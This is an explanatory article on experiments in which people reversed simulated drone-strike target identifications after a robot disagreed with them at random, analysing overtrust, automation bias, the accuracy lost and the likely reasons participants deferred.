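# Overtrust in random AI advice in simulated drone strike decisions

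## The two experiments and what they found

In 2024, four researchers from the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University published two experiments on how readily people let a machine change their minds about whether to kill. Participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally, heard a robot agree or disagree, judged again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had no information about the target and agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants switched to its answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, concluded that people have "a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI" when they make grave decisions without being sure of the facts.

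Armed forces already use similar software, called decision-support systems, which recommend a course of action that a person can accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American example, the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The person who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, so it matters how easily people give up their own judgment when a machine's advice contradicts it.

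Holbrook and colleagues chose drone strikes as one example of decisions that people must make with incomplete information, often without being able to tell at the time whether they chose correctly. Emergency triage is another example. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the experiments, but the researchers did not aim to copy military procedure.

### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

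The experiments use a definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the agent's advice, whatever the person's attitude to the agent. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities.

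Trust usually leads to reliance, but not always. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). A participant who changes an answer after hearing the robot has relied on it, but inferring that the participant also trusted it requires other evidence.

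*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) uses "automation bias" to mean the tendency to rely on an AI decision aid more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discard an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is worth considering. Lee and See's review describes real cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

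Automation bias produces two kinds of mistakes. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice. The drone task could produce only errors of commission, because the robot gave a verdict every time.

### One trial from start to finish

Each participant completed 12 trials. In each trial, a self-flying drone arrived at a different destination, and the participant saw eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings one after another, for 650 milliseconds each with no pause between them (5.2 seconds in total). Four photographs carried a checkmark, the symbol for an enemy, and four carried a tilde, the symbol for a civilian ally. One photograph from the third to sixth positions then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted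 to think.

The participant then had to say which symbol had appeared on the photograph. This first answer, the initial threat identification, required remembering a symbol shown for well under a second and did not require skill in reading aerial photographs. The participant also rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

Next the robot gave its opinion. For example, it said that it too had seen an enemy checkmark or, in a disagreement trial, that it thought the image had contained an ally symbol. The participant then answered the same question again and gave a new confidence rating. A reversal is a second answer that is the opposite of the first.

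The robot then responded to the participant's second answer. It thanked participants who had switched to its view and repeated its disagreement to those who had not, with lines such as "I still think these are allies". The participant then chose whether to fire the missile or withdraw. If they fired, an animation showed the site exploding.

Holbrook and colleagues deliberately never told participants whether they had been right, so participants could not learn whether the robot had been right either. Many laboratory studies of uncertainty tell people the odds, such as a 50% chance of a good outcome, so that they can calculate the risk. Participants in these experiments did not have the relevant odds, a condition that decision researchers call ambiguity. They did not know how good the robot was and had only a rough sense of how good their own memory was.

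The researchers also used pilot tests to make the task hard enough that participants had a reason to listen to the robot, but not so hard that they had no reason to resist it. The results suggest that this worked. Mean confidence in the first answer was about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment and 56 in the second. Initial accuracy, the share of first answers that were correct, was 72.1% and 65.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

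### What participants heard and what was true

Before the trials, participants watched a slideshow that explained the task and was meant to make them feel its stakes. It showed a drone launching a missile, the devastation after a strike, and civilians, including children. The researchers asked participants to treat the simulation as seriously as they could. They told participants that violent enemies, such as members of the extremist group ISIS, occupied some destinations and that civilian allies occupied the others.

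Participants also learned that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire would protect nobody. They could save the innocent only by identifying targets correctly. Without this framing, participants who disliked the idea of killing might have withdrawn every time, and the researchers would have learned little about the influence of the robot's advice. In interviews after the first experiment and in survey answers, participants indicated that they had taken the task seriously.

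The researchers presented the robot as a partner that would give an independent assessment. In its scripted introduction, the robot said that it was programmed to process imagery like that in the simulation, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions belonged to the participant. It also claimed that its software was separate from the software that displayed the photographs. Without this claim, participants could reasonably have suspected that the robot had access to the correct answers. In the single practice trial, the robot always agreed with the participant.

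The robot did not process any images. In the laboratory it turned towards the photographs as they appeared, as though it were watching, but this movement was programmed. It followed a schedule fixed in advance, agreeing with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreeing in the other half. Because the photographs were shown in random order, the schedule was unrelated to the right answers, so over many trials the robot would be right about half the time, however good the participant's memory was. Participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but did not know that its advice gave them no information about the right answer.

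### Participants and robots

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, who received course credit. Their average age was 21, and 78.5% were women. For 66 of them, the robot was physically present. It was a RoboThespian, a commercial humanoid 1.75 metres tall, with a moving torso, arms and fingers and a face projected from inside its head. It stood two metres from the participant's table. The other 69 saw an animated version of the same robot, projected at the same height and about the same distance away. Both versions behaved identically. Participants wore a microphone, and speech-recognition software let the robot respond to a spoken "yes" or "no" while it explained the task, without a human operator controlling its replies.

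The second experiment moved the task online and drew on a broader group, 423 adults in the United States, recruited through the platform Prolific for $4.50 each. Their average age was 42, and 42.8% were women. Each of them met one of three virtual robots:

- The Interactive Humanoid (146 participants) was the animated robot from the first experiment, with the same face, gestures and speech.
- The Interactive Nonhumanoid (139 participants) was a motionless device with cameras and a display that moved with its voice. It spoke the same lines as the humanoid.
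- The Nonhumanoid (138 participants) was the same device, and it explained the task aloud in the same way. During the trials, however, it stayed silent, showed its verdict in a text box and did not react to what the participant chose.

Holbrook and colleagues preregistered both experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The plans, materials, videos of every condition and full data are on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, under the identifier cv2b9. In one departure from the plan, the first sample exceeded its target of 100. Delays in the software for another study left time to test 145 people, ten of whom the researchers then excluded because equipment had failed. Adding participants after looking at the results can make a chance pattern look like a finding. This is of little concern here, because the effect of disagreement was very large and appeared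 again in a second sample three times the size.

### How often participants reversed

In the first experiment, participants reversed their threat identification in 58.3% of trials when the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, they repeated their first answer in 98.8% of trials. The corresponding figures in the second experiment were 67.3% and 97.8%. The robot's form made little difference to these rates.

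When the AI agreed with them, participants changed their answers in only 1.2% of trials in the first experiment and 2.2% in the second. These trials give a rough estimate of how often people who are unsure change an answer for no particular reason when asked twice. The estimate is imperfect, because agreement probably encouraged people to keep their answers and no group answered twice without advice. Even so, spontaneous changes seem unlikely to account for more than a small part of the gap of 57 to 65 percentage points between disagreement and agreement trials.

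Holbrook and colleagues had predicted that disagreement would lead to reversals, and uncertain people do often give way when someone contradicts them. But the researchers were struck by how often it happened, given that simulated deaths were at stake and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

They measured reversals in the decision to kill separately, by comparing the final choice with the first threat identification. Participants counted as reversing if they first identified an ally and then fired, or first identified an enemy and then withdrew. After the robot disagreed, this happened in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. This measure is not equivalent to a repeat of the threat identification, because firing a missile is a more serious act than naming a symbol, even in a simulation, and the robot had made its additional comment in the meantime.

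In the first experiment, participants reversed their decisions to kill more often than their identifications, by 3.6 percentage points. In at least that share of disagreement trials, they kept their identification but then acted against it. Some may have yielded to the robot's repeated dissent, and others may have been unwilling to fire, whatever they thought they had seen. The second explanation has some support. In both experiments, participants were more likely to reverse after first identifying an enemy than after first identifying an ally, and this difference was larger for the decision to kill than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

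Accounts of the research often reduce the results to "two-thirds". UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), opens by reporting that about two-thirds of people allowed the robot to change their minds, but later says that subjects changed their minds "about two-thirds of the time". Only the second wording matches what the researchers measured. The percentages are shares of disagreement trials, and each participant contributed six, for a total of about 810 in the first experiment and 2,538 in the second. An average of 67.3% could mean that everyone reversed about four times out of six, or that two-thirds of the participants reversed every time and the rest never did.

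Two-thirds also describes the second experiment better than the first, where the figure was closer to three-fifths. Pooling all the cases gives about 65%, but three-quarters of them come from the second experiment's online sample.

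## Was following the robot a mistake?

Calling the result overtrust implies that participants made a mistake. The experiments were designed so that the robot's advice carried no information, and the reversal rates show that participants often followed it anyway. But the case for a mistake also depends on participants having had reason to doubt the advice, which is much harder to establish.

### What the advice was worth

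The robot was right in about half of all trials, but much less often when it contradicted the participant. Only two answers were possible, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If *p* is the participant's initial accuracy, the robot was right in 1 − *p* of disagreement trials, or about 28% in the first experiment and 35% in the second. When it agreed, it was right as often as the participant, in about 72% and 65% of trials. The agreement and disagreement rates average to 50% in each experiment.

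The calculation assumes that participants' initial accuracy was the same whether the robot agreed or disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues give only one initial accuracy figure for each experiment, but the assumption is safe because the robot agreed or disagreed on a fixed schedule while the photographs came in random order.

A participant who knew that the robot's advice was random should have ignored it. Someone with a 72% chance of being right before the robot disagreed still had a 72% chance afterwards, and switching would have cut it to 28%.

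### How much accuracy participants lost

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| The same, if reversals had ignored correctness (calculated) | 46% | 45% |
| Final accuracy over all trials (calculated) | 63% | 53% |

In the half of trials where the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 23.7 in the second. In the other half, where it agreed, they kept nearly all their answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. Averaged over all trials, final accuracy was roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Over a session of 12 targets, the robot's advice led participants to make an average of between one and one and a half extra mistakes each.

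UC Merced's press release reports that participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and that accuracy fell to "about 50%" for their final choices. In the first experiment, the 50% figure fits only the trials where the robot disagreed with the participant's first choice, not the session as a whole.

Participants might have followed the robot blindly, or they might have given up mainly the answers that were wrong. The accuracy figures allow a rough test, which the paper does not include. Let *r* be the reversal rate. If participants reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after disagreement would be

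*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

The first term is the share of trials in which participants kept a right answer, and the second is the share in which they abandoned a wrong one. The published figures give a result of about 46% in the first experiment and 45% in the second.

Participants in the first experiment did better than this, at 53.8%. That result implies that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This agrees closely with the paper's statistical model, in which the odds of a reversal were about 2.3 times as high when the first answer was wrong. Participants apparently had some sense of which memories to rely on. But because most of their first answers were right, they reversed nearly two right answers for each wrong one they corrected.

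Two results from the second experiment are hard to reconcile. Accuracy after disagreement was 41.3%, worse than blind switching would have produced. The same calculation implies that participants reversed about 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that these participants, too, were less likely to reverse right answers. In their model, the odds of reversing a wrong answer were about 2.1 times the odds of reversing a right one. If that ratio held across the pooled trials, accuracy after disagreement should have been about 52%.

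Chance differences between agreement and disagreement trials cannot explain the gap. Initial accuracy would have had to be about 85% in disagreement trials and 45% in agreement trials, which is not credible with more than 2,500 trials of each kind. Differences between people might explain it, because the model accounts for some participants reversing more than others and the pooled percentages do not. Suppose that inattentive participants guessed and then repeated their guesses, while attentive ones remembered more symbols and also listened more to the robot. Right answers would then come mostly from the people who switched most, even if each of those people switched less often when right. One of the published figures could also be wrong. Counting reversals of right and wrong answers separately in the open data would settle the matter. Until someone does that, the second experiment is weak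 evidence that knowing the right answer protected people from bad advice. Accuracy did fall overall, since even 52% would be well below the initial 65%.

### When switching is reasonable

A choice can turn out badly and still have been sensible given what the person knew. Suppose a participant has a chance *p* of being right and believes that the robot is right with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, the probability that only the participant is right is *p*(1 − *q*), and the probability that only the robot is right is (1 − *p*)*q*. The second probability is larger whenever *q* is larger than *p*, so a participant who believes that the robot is more accurate should switch when they disagree.

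A participant who is 55% sure of an answer and thinks the robot is right 75% of the time should conclude, if the robot disagrees, that it has a 71% chance of being right. This figure assumes that human and robot make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often and the figure changes, but the more accurate of the two is still more likely to be right when they disagree.

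The relevant *p* is the chance that a particular answer is right, so a sensible participant would keep an answer based on a clear memory and give up one that was nearly a guess. Participants' mean confidence was about 55 out of 100. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so this figure does not translate directly into a probability, but it suggests that many answers were near-guesses.

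Participants believed the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues asked them to rate how capable they and the robot were of making these identifications, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). The average rating was 3.78 for the robot, close to "good", and 2.85 for themselves, slightly below "fair". Participants gave these ratings after the trials, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. If the ratings reflect what they believed during the task, switching was the right choice for a typical participant who wanted to identify targets correctly.

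The belief was false, since participants in that experiment identified 65% of targets correctly without help and the robot was right half the time. Whether they reasoned badly therefore depends on whether they should have known it was false.

### Could participants have found out?

Without feedback, participants' main clue to the robot's quality was how often it disagreed with them. Two good observers will usually give the same answer, and frequent disagreement suggests that at least one of them is poor. The expected rate of disagreement is

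*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

A participant who was right 72% of the time would expect to disagree with a 90% accurate robot about four times in 12 trials. With a random robot, the expected number is six, and every participant got six. That many disagreements is only about 2.2 times as likely with the random robot as with the accurate one. Someone who started out thinking there was a one-in-ten chance that the robot was random, and that it was otherwise 90% accurate, should have raised that chance to about one in five by the end of the session. From the same starting point, reaching odds of 20 to 1 that the robot was random would have taken nearly 80 trials.

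A participant who was right only 55% of the time could have learned almost nothing from disagreeing with the robot, because someone that inaccurate disagrees often with good and bad advisers alike. Such a person would expect 5.5 disagreements in 12 trials even with a robot that was 90% accurate. Starting from the same one-in-ten suspicion, they would need about 1,600 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1.

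A robot's disagreement is stronger evidence against it when the person is sure of the answer. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, a robot that is 90% accurate should disagree with it only 18% of the time, while a random robot would disagree half the time. Such a disagreement is therefore nearly three times as likely with a random robot, although each agreement on such an answer is evidence that the robot is accurate. Participants with several vivid memories thus had better evidence against the robot than the total number of disagreements gave them.

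People can use this kind of evidence if they get enough of it. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. Participants then heard recorded advice from one of four advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. The 23 participants who got no feedback after each trial were still influenced more by the more accurate advisers. Their own accuracy was about 71%, close to that in the first drone experiment, but they heard each adviser 100 times and could compare it with three others, while participants in the drone task had 12 trials with one robot.

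People seem to learn much less from less experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five two-choice questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student on a question the student had felt unsure about. Without feedback, it persuaded 90% of students in the group where it had always been right, 88% where it had been right half the time and 89% where it had always been wrong. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 95% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%.

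The students had even less information for judging their adviser than the drone participants. The chatbot agreed with them in two of the first four conversations, whatever its accuracy, so counting disagreements would not have helped. It also argued its case at length, while the robot only stated a verdict. Still, the experiment shows that people may continue to follow a useless adviser when nothing reveals the right answers. Even without feedback, the students judged that the chatbot that was always right had made fewer errors than the others, but this did not change how often it persuaded them in the last conversation.

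Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants had enough warning, because the robot said it was fallible, the stakes were grave, and it often disagreed with them. They suggest that participants might reasonably have inferred that the robot was faulty and ignored it.

The robot's admission that it could be wrong is weak evidence, because a robot that is right nine times out of ten could say the same. Participants needed to know whether it made more mistakes than they did. It had told them that it was programmed to process this kind of image, which suggested competence. High stakes are a reason to think carefully, but they do not favour a person's first answer over a better-informed second opinion. The stakes could justify treating the robot's two verdicts differently. Someone who considered killing a civilian worse than sparing an enemy should have accepted "ally" more readily than "enemy",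 and participants did lean that way. The robot's frequent disagreement was a clue, but a small one for most people.

Whether following the robot was a mistake depends largely on how accurate a person should assume an unfamiliar machine to be. Someone who considered every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely would start with an average estimate of 75%, which is higher than participants' own accuracy in either experiment. After six disagreements in 12 trials, a person who knew that they were right 72% of the time should have lowered that estimate to about 70%. For that person, following the robot would have been slightly better than relying on their own judgment at first, but slightly worse by the end. A less accurate participant would still have had reason to follow it, while someone who began with a low enough estimate of the robot's accuracy would have had reason not to follow it at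 all.

### Reliability and evidence as standards

Lee and See define overtrust by comparing a person's trust with what the system can actually do, regardless of what the person was able to learn about it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers do not agree on a single definition of appropriate trust, but often link it to a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. By this standard, the drone participants overtrusted the robot, because they rated its competence as nearly "good" when it was performing at chance.

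*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the standard for behaviour. It defines reliance on an AI as the probability that a person chooses its recommendation when it differs from their own. In the drone task, this is the reversal rate. Over-reliance means relying on the AI more than would a rational decision-maker who knows how accurate both sources are and chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff. With a random robot and first answers better than guesses, the rational rate is zero, so the full reversal rates of 58.3% and 67.3% count as over-reliance.

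The reversal rate alone does not measure how much harm the over-reliance did. Guo and colleagues point out that if the person and the AI are both guessing, the expected result is the same however much the person relies on the AI. They therefore measure mistakes by the payoff lost, which in the drone task corresponds to the fall in accuracy.

They also distinguish false beliefs about an AI's accuracy from poor choices given those beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot is 90% accurate and follows it has made only the first kind of error. The drone results fit this description well, at least for participants who rated the robot above themselves.

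In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can support a claim that people are biased only if it gives participants the information a rational person would need to find the best choice. They give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. Researchers should judge that decision by the forecast, even if the day turns out dry. They found that only 10 of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions met this requirement in at least one condition.

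The drone experiments provide no benchmark for calling it irrational to follow the robot, because participants knew neither the robot's accuracy nor their own. The experiments were meant to show what people do without that information, and they are informative about that. Much of the accuracy participants lost could be what Hullman and colleagues call "prior loss", which is performance people lose because their starting beliefs differ from the ones researchers use to judge them.

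*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports that people followed an AI's advice even when it conflicted with contextual information available to them. This is overtrust judged by the evidence people had, as well as by the AI's reliability. But people who don't know how accurate a system is do not always defer to it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying targets in combat, in which participants relied on the aid less if they did not know its reliability.

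The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If people hold false beliefs about a system, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them how accurate it has been. If they choose badly despite accurate beliefs, measures that make them think harder may help. Holbrook and colleagues propose measures of the second kind, such as a period of deliberation before the advice arrives. But their participants already had unlimited time to think and committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and they still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Neither experiment included a group told in advance that the robot was right only half the time, which would have shown whether false beliefs were the cause.

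## Why participants changed their answers

Participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, but that does not establish why they changed their answers to match its advice. They may have doubted their own memory, seen the robot as intelligent, seen it as human, or found it uncomfortable to keep disagreeing with it. Several of these reasons could apply to the same person, and the experiments only partly separate them.

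### Uncertainty

Participants mostly gave up the answers they felt least sure of. The table shows their mean confidence on the scale from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence in answers kept despite disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Initial confidence in answers reversed after disagreement | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Change when the robot agreed and the participant kept the answer | +16 | +16 |
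| Change when the robot disagreed and the participant kept the answer | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change when the robot disagreed and the participant reversed | −0.5 | +4.0 |

The 17-point gap is large, but individual ratings varied widely around each mean. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen kept answer would have been rated higher than a randomly chosen reversed one only about 70% of the time. Participants therefore reversed many answers they had felt fairly sure of.

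*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar relationship across 206 trials in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. Neither study manipulated confidence, so the people who gave low ratings may also have been more inclined to yield in general.

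Doubt makes a person willing to change an answer, but it does not explain why the robot's advice was enough to change it. Part of the reason may be that the task offered only two answers. A participant left completely undecided by the robot's disagreement still had to pick one, and picking the robot's answer counted as a reversal. However, an "I don't know" option might not have reduced reversals much. In an experiment with 853 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that 35% of responses were "I don't know" without AI advice and only 1% with it. When money was at stake, the figure with advice was still only 7%.

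The confidence ratings also show roughly how much participants believed the robot. They became considerably more confident when it agreed with them, so they treated its opinion as evidence. But those who reversed ended up about as confident in the robot's answer as they had been in their own. If they had considered the robot far more accurate than themselves, they should have become more confident after switching. Being 55% sure both before and after switching is consistent with believing that the robot is right only about 60% of the time.

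These numbers are only illustrative, because the confidence scale did not measure probability. If it had, confidence in a chosen answer should not have fallen below 50, since there were only two options, but mean confidence in reversed answers was below 50 in the first experiment. Holbrook and colleagues also conclude that participants gave in while still unsure whether the robot was right.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found a similar pattern in a medical task. They asked 81 people to choose diagnoses for fictional patients and then played them a scripted AI recommendation. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those in which it confirmed their choice. When the AI confirmed their choice, their confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale. When it contradicted them, confidence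 fell by 0.36 points among those who kept their diagnosis and rose by 0.24 among those who switched.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's existing beliefs. The drone results could have the same cause, but the comparison is uneven because people whose confidence falls most after a contradiction will often switch answers, and their next rating then refers to the new answer. Those who keep their original answer are the people the contradiction affected least, so their small loss of confidence understates its effect.

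### Perceived intelligence

After the last trial, participants rated the robot on a standard questionnaire that includes five-point scales between opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent". Average intelligence ratings were close to 4 for every version of the robot. Participants who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often and gained more confidence when it agreed with them. With each standard deviation increase in the rating, the odds of reversal were about 1.7 times as high in the first experiment and 1.9 times as high in the second.

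In the second experiment, participants who rated the robot as more capable relative to themselves reversed their answers more often. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) summarises earlier experiments in which people also conformed more when a task was hard and the other party seemed competent, whether that party was a human, a computer or a robot.

However, participants gave all these ratings after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly result from following the robot. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) gives some evidence for this. People who received AI advice were afterwards more confident in the AI's information than people who did not, and those who relied on the advice more gained more confidence in the AI, whatever they had thought of it beforehand.

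Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also tended to rate it as more likeable, safe, lifelike and humanlike. Some may have had a good impression of the robot and rated it highly on everything. Randomly assigning people to hear that the robot was excellent or mediocre at the task would test the effect of perceived competence directly.

### Human likeness

Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to have more influence than its projected image. They cite research by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more willing to follow a robot's odd suggestion to throw books in the trash when it was in the room than when it was on a screen. In the first drone experiment, physical presence made no detectable difference to identifications, decisions to kill or confidence, although participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86).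 With fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreement trials with the talking humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that gave its verdict as text. Holbrook and colleagues report that the two talking robots influenced participants modestly more, and conclude that humanlike interaction matters more than a humanlike body.

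Even that conclusion is shaky, because the differences behind it could easily be chance. The talking robots led the text machine by 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points. Each difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points if every trial were independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the same people answered repeatedly. The paper's significant result is for an interaction, which tests whether the gap between agreement and disagreement trials varied from robot to robot, so it also depends on the very few reversals that followed agreement.

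The experiment was also a weak test of the effect of human likeness, because participants found the robots similarly humanlike. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.61 for the humanoid, 2.54 for the talking machine and 2.30 for the text machine.

Other research disagrees on whether humanlike voices and personalities make people more or less likely to follow an AI. Schreuter and colleagues (2021) found that people taking a general knowledge quiz conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni with the opposite result. In a trivia task, the more humanlike people found an AI, the less often they changed their answers to match it. In a study of moral judgments, people liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more.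 Georgia Tech attributes this to automation bias, since people tend to see machines as more objective than humans.

Scott-Sharoni's results also show why trust ratings cannot stand in for measures of behaviour. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) found that people who saw a financial chatbot as more humanlike reported more trust in it, but people do not always follow an adviser more when they like or trust it more.

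Human likeness seems to have mattered more in experiments on emergencies. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), people followed a robot in an ordinary task before a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke appeared. According to CBS News, every volunteer followed the robot's instructions in the emergency, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, later worked on the drone experiments.

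*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) summarises research in which people followed robots away from clearly marked exits and towards obvious danger, especially when the robot looked human. UC Merced's *How I AI* reports that people in the university's simulated emergencies followed humanoid robots significantly more often than mechanical-looking ones. Many of these simulations use virtual reality, but this may not distort the results much. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people chose similar exits and trusted the robot to a similar degree in a virtual evacuation and a matching physical one.

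Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a machine suits the job. A box with cameras looks as well equipped as a humanoid to classify photographs, but a humanoid might seem better at reading a person's intentions or leading people out of a building. Consistent with this idea, Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, found that people were less willing to trust a nonhumanoid household robot with belongings and private information, partly because they considered it less intelligent and less likeable.

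In the drone task, by contrast, intelligence ratings did not differ significantly among the three virtual robots. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also compared a humanlike voice with a machine-like one. Listeners found the humanlike voice warmer and more trustworthy but no more competent, and the choice of voice did not detectably change how often they revised their diagnoses. A humanlike design may therefore increase reliance mainly when it makes a machine seem better at the task.

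### Social pressure

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people conform. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others are probably right. In normative conformity, they go along to gain acceptance or avoid social penalties. Only informational conformity involves trusting the other party's judgment.

The talking robots thanked participants and repeatedly objected, which could have made participants feel social pressure. The robots could also challenge a participant who decided not to fire: "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" A participant might have changed their answer to avoid another awkward exchange.

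Holbrook and colleagues argue that conformity alone cannot explain the results, because participants who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. If people had yielded only out of politeness or deference to authority, their opinion of its competence should not have mattered. This is a reasonable argument that perceived competence played some part, but it is weakened by its reliance on ratings made after the task. It also does not rule out social pressure, and the researchers allow that participants may have had both motives.

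The text machine provides better evidence because it put little of this pressure on participants. They reversed their answers only about three percentage points less often with it than with the talking robots. Some pressure may have remained, since the machine had introduced itself aloud as a partner and participants may have thought the researchers wanted them to use its advice.

One result hints at a social effect. Participants who reversed after the text machine disagreed became 6.8 points more confident on average, compared with 2.6 points for those who reversed after the humanoid disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues had predicted that the humanoid would influence confidence more. Perhaps some people gave in to the humanoid without being persuaded, although the difference in confidence gains is small.

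Experiments with other AI advisers also suggest that normative pressure is weak. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to predict incomes, reoffending and dating choices with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. People with one adviser reported little pressure, and the pressure they felt barely correlated with how often they switched. Their ratings of the AI's intelligence did not correlate significantly with switching either, but each group had 30 people or fewer, so the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Zhong, in *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, found that humans and AI had similar informational influence, while normative influence was stronger in human teams.

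Authority is a different kind of social influence. CBS News reports that the researchers thought participants in the 2016 evacuation experiment saw the robot as an authority figure. Participants in the drone study had less reason to see their robot that way, because it told them that the final decisions were theirs.

No participant in the drone experiments received advice from a human, so the results cannot show that people defer to AI more than they would to another person. The experiments also lacked a group that knew the robot was guessing. If people in that group had still reversed their answers more often when the robot disagreed, this would have shown that hearing a different answer can sway people even when they have no reason to believe it.

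### Why "enemy" answers gave way more easily

In both experiments, the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high when participants first answered "enemy" as when they first answered "ally". For the decision to kill, the odds of a reversal were 2.1 times as high in the first experiment and 2.3 times as high in the second.

The larger difference in the decision to kill supports the view of Holbrook and colleagues that participants were reluctant to kill. Someone who considers killing a civilian twice as bad as sparing an enemy should fire only when more than two-thirds sure that the target is an enemy. A little doubt raised by the robot's advice would then be enough to stop a strike. The instructions gave participants a reason to fire by warning that surviving enemies would kill civilians, but participants may still have felt more responsible for deaths they caused themselves.

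Reluctance to kill explains the identifications less well, because participants only had to say which symbol had appeared. They may have been thinking ahead to the missile, or some symbols may have been easier to remember than others. Each symbol had the same meaning for everyone, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a symbol's meaning from the effect of its appearance. Swapping the symbols for half of the participants would test whether appearance mattered. Participants who were guessing may also have chosen "enemy" more often, which would have made those answers weaker on average.

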